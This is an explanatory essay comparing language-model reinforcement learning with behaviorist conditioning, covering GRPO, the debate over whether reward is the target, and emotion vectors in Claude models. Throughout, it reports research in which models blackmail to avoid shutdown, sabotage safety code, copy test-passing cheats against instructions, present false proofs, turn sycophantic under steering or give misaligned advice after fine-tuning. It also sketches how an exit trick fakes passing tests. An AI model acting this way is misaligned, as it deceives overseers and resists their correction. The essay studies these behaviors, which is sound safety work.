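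The scores can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. In the usual version, a one-point lead means that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read. Paul Christiano and colleagues laid the groundwork for this method in 2017. Researchers first applied it to narrow tasks such as summarization and later to general assistants, as *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes. In mathematics and programming, the scores can come from an automatic check, such as running the model's code against tests.

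Developers now use both kinds of score. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes human feedback as a standard step and credits automatic checks with large recent gains in reasoning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents, example conversations and then a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. The leading companies don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much each part contributes.

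### How a score changes the model

Most of these methods use some version of the policy gradient:

**change in θ = α × A × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)**

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, and π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model gives this answer to this prompt. ∇ is the gradient, the direction to move the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α (alpha) is the step size. A is the advantage, how much better the answer scored than some baseline. The update makes the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if A is always 1 and the answer comes from a source other than the model.

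In the simplest version of reward-based training, every token in an answer gets the same credit, including tokens that had nothing to do with its success. Skinner similarly reported in 1948 that pigeons fed at regular intervals, whatever they did, came to repeat movements they had happened to make before the food arrived. Over many answers, the irrelevant tokens appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their credit mostly cancels out.

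Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes four answers to a math problem and a checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) defines an answer's advantage as its score minus the mean, divided by the sum of the standard deviation and a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

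| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | Rises |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Falls |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Falls |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | Rises |

If only the first answer had been right, the mean reward would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer's advantage would be about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four answers were right, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. This is similar to blocking in Kamin's experiments, where rats learned almost nothing from a shock that was already fully predicted.

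Two further terms keep the changes small. *SVoT* (2026), which trains models to reason about space, gives the standard form of both. The first, clipping, removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one round. With a limit of 20%, for example, if a token's probability starts at 0.10, there is no incentive to raise it further once it passes 0.12. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself.

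According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), developers trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO. Researchers were still building on the method in 2026, for example in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*.

### The engineer and the pigeon trainer

As a procedure, reinforcement learning for language models is close to how Skinner taught a pigeon to hold its head high. Both have to start from something the learner already does occasionally, so Skinner picked a height that the pigeon's head seldom reached. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the same limit in experiments with artificial reasoning problems, where reinforcement learning added real ability only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but not out of reach.

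The resemblance is weaker for extinction. A pigeon eventually stops pecking when the food stops. If a checker starts giving every answer a 0, GRPO doesn't weaken the habit, because it compares each answer's score with the group's mean, which is also 0. To remove a habit, the engineer has to score some alternative higher. Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so repeated failures in use don't weaken a tendency.

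The size and sign of a score also have no effect on their own. Multiplying all four scores in the example by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, whereas stronger shocks made Annau's rats more afraid. Scores of −1, −2, −2 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the software can reinforce an answer that has a negative score. It is therefore hard to describe a low score as a punishment, except in the technical sense of making an answer rarer.

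Classical conditioning needs an unconditioned stimulus, such as the noise that made Albert cry. A language model has no reaction to a reward score that training could transfer to a prompt, so the training can't attach an existing fear to a new signal in the way Watson described.

The learner's existing behavior also matters. A pigeon already pecks, walks and moves its head before the experiment, and a pretrained model has already learned the habits of the people and fictional characters in its training text, including ways of sounding frightened or angry. Anthropic tries to train its assistant Claude to be warm and empathetic, but the company's *persona selection model* describes human-like behavior as the default, not something developers have to instill. A model may therefore write like a frightened person even if nobody rewarded it for doing so.

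In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether a badly designed reward had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what its pretraining text led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test of sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. That fits their explanation, though it doesn't rule out some contribution from rewards. A model's apparent wish to survive need not come from reward-based training, just as a person can dislike spiders without ever having had a bad experience with one.

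### What reward is to a model

Skinner's pigeon saw the tray open and ate the grain, but a language model ordinarily doesn't receive its score. The training software uses the score to calculate a change in the weights, and the changed model produces the next answer.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people misunderstand reward because the word suggests something pleasant that the learner wants. Suppose an engineer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever inside the robot led it to recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but this gives it no reason to press the button, since nothing has reinforced trying to. Turner therefore prefers to view reward as a "reinforcement schedule" rather than a statement of the robot's goal. He limits the argument to policy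 gradients and similar methods that don't plan with a model of the world.

Christiano replied that a system that understands its situation well can usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to do the task. If so, training should tend to select for reward seeking. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that the order matters, because a system that comes to care about the task first may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Lukas Finnveden thought this avoidance would work less well when the rewards are always slightly wrong. For instance, if a human rater prefers a confident answer to a correct one, thinking about the rater always earns the system slightly more reward.

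Turner's argument is strong against the claim that reward training produces reward seekers by definition, but weaker as a prediction about language models, because they are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. The idea of pleasing a grader is therefore available from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen it if acting on it earns more reward. Turner acknowledged that he hadn't analyzed what pretraining changes. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that one model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued, though researchers dispute why.

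Both sides agree about what the score does during training but disagree about what kind of tendency results. Psychologists had a similar argument about whether a well-trained rat jumps out of habit or because it expects a shock if it stays put. They called the training conditioning either way, so a model trained with reward would be conditioned whether or not it aimed at reward.

The model never receives its reward as input, which is a more serious difficulty for the comparison, but not a decisive one. Psychologists count electrical stimulation of the brain as a reinforcer, although it bypasses the senses, and Skinner identified reinforcers only by their effect on behavior. But when a rat's brain is stimulated, the brain itself does the learning. With a language model, separate software uses the scores to adjust the model, and the company doesn't include that software when it releases the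 model. Training can therefore be described as something like operant conditioning if the learner is the model and this software together, but if the learner is only the model, training is better described as the software modifying it, much as a surgeon might modify a brain.

### A critic that nobody keeps

Mowrer's theory offers the most promising place to look for a learned emotion. In its actor-critic version, the critic's estimate corresponds to fear and the actor's preferences correspond to avoidance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that GRPO simplifies, trains such a critic. As the model writes, the critic estimates how well the answer will score. If the model makes a mistake early in a proof, the estimate might drop from 0.8 to 0.2.

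GRPO has no critic. *SmartSnap* (2025), which trains models to collect evidence that they have completed a task, explains that removing the critic saves a good deal of computing and memory. The software replaces the critic with the average of the group's scores, which it uses once and discards. This average is not an expectation that the model holds, unlike the expectation in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which belongs to the animal and affects how it behaves on the next trial.

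Even with PPO, the finished model normally writes its answers without the critic. The rat in the earlier example would keep jumping even if the signal's value were deleted after the sixth trial, because its preference for jumping would remain. A policy might similarly keep avoiding topics or mistakes that it learned to avoid from the critic's estimates, even after the critic is removed.

A policy with only preferences would lack the fear that returned in Solomon's dogs when they couldn't jump. If a user blocked its usual response, it would give the next most probable one.

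The answer is less clear if the critic and the policy share weights. In some systems, the critic is a separate network, but in others it is a small extra output on the policy's network. In the second case, training the critic also changes the layers that produce the answers. Those layers may learn to encode that an answer is going badly, and they would still do so after the engineers removed the extra output. The policy might use that information, for example by rechecking its work.

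Shared weights make a leftover estimate of success more likely, but they aren't necessary for it. Detecting when a solution is failing also helps a model trained with GRPO score better, so it too may develop such an estimate. In either case, researchers would have to find the estimate and alter it to learn whether it affects the model's behavior. Predicting failure also isn't enough to make it fear, because Mowrer's animals learned from a shock that already hurt, whereas a critic learns from scores that matter only because it is trained to predict them.

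### Learning from reasons

Much of what a language model learns doesn't depend on consequences. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where an AI could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. At first it did so 22% of the time. After they trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, the rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then used examples in which the assistant made the same choice but also explained the values behind it, and the rate fell to about 3%. Another set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like scenarios. The assistant faced no temptation in those conversations, so the model had no examples of resisting temptation that it could copy.

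A theory based only on the final act can't explain why the explanations helped, because the act was right in both sets. A behaviorist could reply that explaining is also behavior, and that the model learned to produce explanations, which then guided its choices. This reply is reasonable, but it abandons the simplest account of conditioning, in which trainers get the behavior they want by reinforcing that behavior. The experiment also didn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. The instructions that drew out the explanations may have improved the examples in other ways, and the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final rewriting step for the advice examples.

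Most of these experiments used imitation rather than reward, though the researchers report similar effects when using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning. They also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one comparison. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. People learn in a comparable way when told that a dog bites. But the researchers caution that these methods can't replace good rewards and might not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage it.

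OpenAI has moved its written guidance in a similar direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganizes the company's description of how its models should behave around five values, including honesty and care, with the stated aim of good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods for teaching these values but hasn't yet shared the results. OpenAI also admits that its models don't fully follow the document, so the update is evidence of how the company wants its models to behave but not of how they learn.

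Examples still matter even when the aim is to teach principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases. Similarly, practice with the long ellipse didn't prepare Pavlov's dog for the nearly round one.

Reasons can also change what someone wants without any new reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a person who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. De Font Reaulx still classes this as reinforcement learning, on the view that rewards are only one source of evidence about what is valuable. That view seems right for people, but it makes the term cover much more than policy-gradient training, which needs a score for every change it makes.

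### Copying a teammate's cheat

A model can also pick up a behavior while its weights stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) programming problems with one wrong test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents to report any problem they couldn't solve and forbade them to write code to fit the test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

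When agents could open a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. None of these agents had yet been rewarded for cheating, but an observer who saw only the results might think they had.

Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still copied it. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater "was penalized". If agents copied only what had worked out well for a teammate, the reversal should have reduced copying much more.

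Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method. The permission seems to come from the label, which agents often mentioned in their written reasoning, and the method comes from the code. A rejected cheat still provides the method. Warnings from honest teammates helped much more when the cheat had no label. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted.

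The effect was mostly temporary. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for a fresh agent whose predecessor had seen an empty record. Unlike a conditioned animal's learning, which stays with the animal, these agents' learning was mostly in the text they were reading.

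Conditioning may still have played a part. Developers often reward coding models for passing tests, which may have made these agents ready to copy anything that passes. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, and Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. Animals imitate too, as Mineka and Cook's monkeys showed. But unlike the monkeys, an agent loses most of what it has learned when the conversation ends.

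### Whether the word fits

Turner comes closest to arguing that the third stage is conditioning, although he defends the word "reinforcement", not "conditioning". He says a score strengthens whatever produced the answer, which is nearly what Skinner said about food. The comparison is useful in practice because an engineer who thinks like Skinner will ask what the scoring actually strengthens instead of assuming that the model has learned what the scoring was meant to teach. For example, rewarding code for passing tests may produce code that passes them by cheating.

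The best case against calling a model "conditioned" comes from the results of Kutasov and colleagues, though they don't discuss the word. They found that explanations had more effect than examples of the right act alone, and that behavior nobody had deliberately rewarded could come from pretraining text. Someone who thinks of the whole model as conditioned may look for a reward behind every tendency and overlook these sources. Readers may also assume that a conditioned model has the reactions of a conditioned animal, which is the kind of problem LeDoux saw with the term "fear conditioning".

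"Operant conditioning" fairly describes the procedure in the third stage, as long as readers don't take the term to mean anything about how the model changes or what it feels. The term describes pretraining and copying a teammate poorly, and "classical conditioning" doesn't fit any of the three stages.

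## 2025–2026: What training leaves in a model

Training can change a language model's behavior in ways that look nothing like what the model practiced. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers, it expressed hostile aims or gave dangerous advice. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested sleeping pills to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions.

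### What an act implies about the actor

Psychologists often explain generalization by how closely a new stimulus resembles the old one. Resemblance had some effect here, because the model misbehaved more often when it had to write its answers in a code-like format. But a bored user's question barely resembles a programming request. Insecure code and dangerous advice are linked mainly by the kind of character who would give both.

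Betley's group tested this by training another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for flawed code to use in a computer security class. This copy learned to write the code but did not become broadly misaligned, presumably because giving people what they ask for doesn't suggest bad intentions.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread after reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for instance by making a program exit in a way that registers as passing the tests. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing such tricks, then rewarded it for passing tests in programming tasks from Claude's actual training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to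 misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time.

The researchers then added a line to the training prompts saying that cheating was acceptable because it would help them study the tasks. The model still learned to cheat almost every time it could, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75–90%. Similarly, a child praised for bluffing at cards learns something different from one praised for fooling a teacher.

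A behaviorist could explain this without mentioning what cheating implies. The permission was present whenever cheating was rewarded and absent in the later tests, so it may have worked as an ordinary signal, like a light that is on only when pecking brings a pigeon food. Betley's group found that arbitrary signals can have this effect. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker, and it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the marker was present but almost never without it. Replacing the permission with an equally noticeable line unrelated to whether cheating is acceptable could separate the two explanations. But even if that line worked just as well, the behaviorist would still have to explain why training a model to write bad code leads it to give bad advice.

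In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Their training therefore seems to have left something closer to what Skinner called a disposition, such as being mean, than to an emotion, which comes and goes with circumstances.

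### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for states that do come and go. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers, an emotion vector, for each of 171 emotion words:

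1. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, which makes 205,200 stories. A character in each story feels the emotion, but the story never names it.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, leaving what was distinctive about each one.
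4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral conversations.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking. As the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions are, and their positions on this dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings. The researchers didn't find this surprising, since even simple representations of word meanings have a similar structure.

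### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behavior by adding or subtracting them while the model was running, a method called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then rated the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, which on the usual chess scale would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

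In a fictional test, the model worked as an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than an honest program could. It could pass by exploiting a regularity in the test lists. The table gives the results of steering at a strength of 0.05, meaning that the added vector was 5% of the typical size of an activation:

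| Change | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an early version of the model. The released version doesn't blackmail anyone because it so often recognizes the scenario as a test. The cheating result was more general. Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

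Some vectors had effects that their names don't suggest. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone doesn't produce it. A little more anger increased blackmail, but a lot more made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which left it without leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations.

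Adding vectors for positive emotions made the model more sycophantic. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, the model normally suggested that he was remembering the paintings that seemed to come true and forgetting the others. With the "loving" vector added, it encouraged him to paint hopeful scenes instead of fearing his gift. Subtracting the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

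### Other models and doubts about the method

Two studies of steering in other models found effects in the expected direction. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering made the target emotion more active in all nine models tested. This measure is very close to what the researchers directly altered, so it isn't strong evidence about behavior. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three raters, who didn't know which text was which, agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. But steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity, which shows that steering too strongly can make a model's output incoherent.

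Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, controlled for this kind of damage. They compared removing emotion directions from two small Qwen models with removing random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy at judging whether tweets were positive or negative by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing the random ones. On movie reviews, the extra loss was smaller and not statistically reliable. Emotion directions therefore seem to matter somewhat more than random ones, but the effect could come from general information about positive and negative language.

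The token that most strongly activates an emotion vector may also have no emotional meaning. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, searched ordinary documents for the token that most strongly activated each of 171 emotion vectors in Google's Gemma 2 27B. For 52.6% of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so the vectors are more useful for finding emotional passages than for identifying which word matters.

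In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that emotion vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. Stories about desperate characters are usually also about people running out of options, so the "desperate" vector might represent that situation. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Positive emotion vectors made the model's destructive actions more likely, and negative ones made them less likely. A vector for perfectionism, a trait rather than an emotion, also made the model more careful. Peiris thinks it's simpler to say that all these vectors move the model between bold and cautious situations.

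In another episode, the "desperate" vector rose while Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable statement, then fell as the model presented a false proof and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose. Peiris finds this hard to explain as emotion because the model had achieved nothing. This part of the argument is weaker, since people also feel relieved about wrong answers they believe are right.

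Peiris also proposes checking whether the emotion vectors are active in episodes where the model hid a violation, which Anthropic reported but analyzed with other tools. If the vectors are inactive, something else drives the concealment, and a safety monitor that looks for desperation would miss it. The dispute matters less for Skinner's theory, because Skinner defined emotions by the circumstances that produce them and the behavior that follows, which is close to Peiris's view.

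### Emotions learned from text

Most of this structure seems to come from pretraining. Hollowell's Gemma model had received no training as an assistant, yet its main emotion dimension correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of pleasantness. The correlation was already 0.48 in the numbers the model assigns to each word before processing any context. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two other models, although how well the intensity of emotions could be recovered depended on which model had written the stories. These studies didn't use steering, so they don't show that the representations affect behavior.

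Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after its later training. The pattern of emotion activations stayed broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. But the later training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful", among others, less active. When a user asked how it felt about being retired, "brooding" rose and "cheerful" fell. The shifts were similar on neutral and difficult prompts, which suggests that the model's tone changed generally, rather than that it learned separate responses to particular situations. Rewards probably contributed, but the later training also includes imitation, so we can't tell how much of the change came from rewards.

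A language model learns from text both what frightens people and how frightened people behave, and later training adjusts when it uses this knowledge. Watson, by contrast, proposed that people start with a few emotional reactions, which then become attached to new things.

Later training could still change how a model responds to particular triggers. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation might reduce cheating. Wolpe's treatment of phobias has a similar aim. It breaks the link between fear and a particular trigger, such as spiders, while leaving the patient able to feel fear.

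### Tendencies, anticipation and feeling

The "desperate" vector meets Skinner's standard fairly well, which requires a group of tendencies to change together. Strengthening the vector made blackmail, cheating and harsh replies more likely. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* proposes a similar standard for interventions meant to improve a model's state. If training removes complaints from a model's answers but the model still refuses harmless requests and lacks confidence, it has probably just stopped expressing the state.

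Steering shows only that an experimenter can produce the pattern, but Skinner's account requires that ordinary events produce it, and there is some evidence that they do. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was generally more active on prompts that led to more blackmail.

The pattern also may not last long enough to count as an emotion. A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. When Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a detector for a speaker's lasting emotional state. It worked on their own dialogues, but on ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They suggest that the model may instead reconstruct the emotion from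 earlier text when needed.

By Mowrer's standard, a signal must arouse a state in advance, and the end of that state must reinforce what the animal did. One of the cheating transcripts partly resembles this, as the "desperate" vector grew more active after each failed test and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. But the model's weights were fixed, so the drop could not have strengthened a habit of cheating. During training, the score reinforces behavior whether or not anything inside the model subsides.

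Mowrer's animals also escape from fear itself. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that the main studies of emotion-like states in language models haven't tested for anything comparable, such as trying to change an internal state as a person does by taking a painkiller. The closest test is an experiment in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which gave models a tool for ending conversations. They tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy. As Williams notes, this relation was much weaker in some models than in others. A model might also have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which would make it both end the conversation and report being unhappy.

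There is better evidence that models evaluate what is coming. Williams describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a Gemma model that predicted which of two tasks the model would choose. Steering along this direction could make the model choose the task it would otherwise have rejected. The direction resembles an actor-critic system's value estimate more than it resembles fear. It is at most part of the mechanism, because removing it left the model's usual choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model.

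LeDoux's warning that a state that causes behavior isn't necessarily a feeling applies to all of these results. Sofroniew and colleagues agree, but their term "functional emotions" may mislead readers as LeDoux's "fear system" did. The model's own words are weak evidence for or against feelings, and they don't always match the vectors. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

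Williams also objects that the model uses the same vectors for its own part in a conversation, for the user and for fictional characters. The vectors may therefore be closer to knowing that a friend is upset than to being upset. Sofroniew and colleagues can reply that the model acts by playing a character, so what it represents about that character's emotions still determines what it does. This is a good reason to study the vectors, but it doesn't make them feelings, since an actor can use a character's grief to decide how to speak without grieving.

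### A suppression test for a language model

Estes and Skinner's method would test a model's conditioned responses without relying on its self-reports. An experimenter would pair an arbitrary symbol with something bad, then show the symbol while the model worked on an unrelated task. Suppose it solves 80 of 100 math problems normally and 60 of 100 when the symbol appears above them. Its suppression ratio would be 60 / (80 + 60), or about 0.43, where 0.50 means no effect.

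Copying the training is harder, because Estes and Skinner shocked the rat regardless of what it did. GRPO trains a model only through differences in score, so giving every answer after the symbol the same low score wouldn't work. The bad event would have to be something that already affects the model, such as a run of impossible tasks that activates the "desperate" vector. The experimenter could train the model to predict text in which the symbol comes before such tasks and a second symbol comes equally often before ordinary ones.

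If the first symbol alone then reduced the number of problems the model solved, the experimenter could subtract the "desperate" vector to see whether performance recovered. Gloomier wording would be weaker evidence, since the model might just be repeating words that had appeared near the symbol. Williams suggests looking for other side effects that moods have in animals. An anxious animal, for example, tends to treat an ambiguous signal as bad news. The main studies haven't tested whether models do the same.

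Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov came closest to such a test in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026). They trained small language models to move through a text maze whose tiles were emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. In one version, a model lost points for stepping on a card index and earned them for stepping on a ruler. They then extracted one vector from moves to the penalized emoji and another from moves to the rewarded one.

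The vectors also affected tasks unrelated to mazes. Adding the penalty vector made a model write more negatively, refuse more requests, express less confidence in its answers and interrupt its reasoning with repeated self-doubt. The reward vector did roughly the opposite. Swapping the emoji gave similar results, so the effects didn't depend on the meanings of the card index and ruler emoji.

Both vectors also worked in models that had never been trained on the maze. Han's team concluded that training had connected the maze to an existing representation of how well things are going. This result is the closest to Watson's idea in these studies, because training seems to have given an existing state new triggers. But the state came from pretraining, and the penalty wasn't essential, since supervised fine-tuning had largely the same effects.

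Unlike in conditioned suppression, the penalty depended on the model's own moves, and the researchers added the vector directly instead of showing the emoji during another task. In the comments on *How's it going?*, his summary of the work, Han wrote that the models didn't seem to like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though his team hadn't studied this rigorously. If the same is true of the penalized emoji, the models learned to avoid a tile in the maze but, unlike Estes and Skinner's rats, which reacted to the tone during another task, did not learn to react to it elsewhere.
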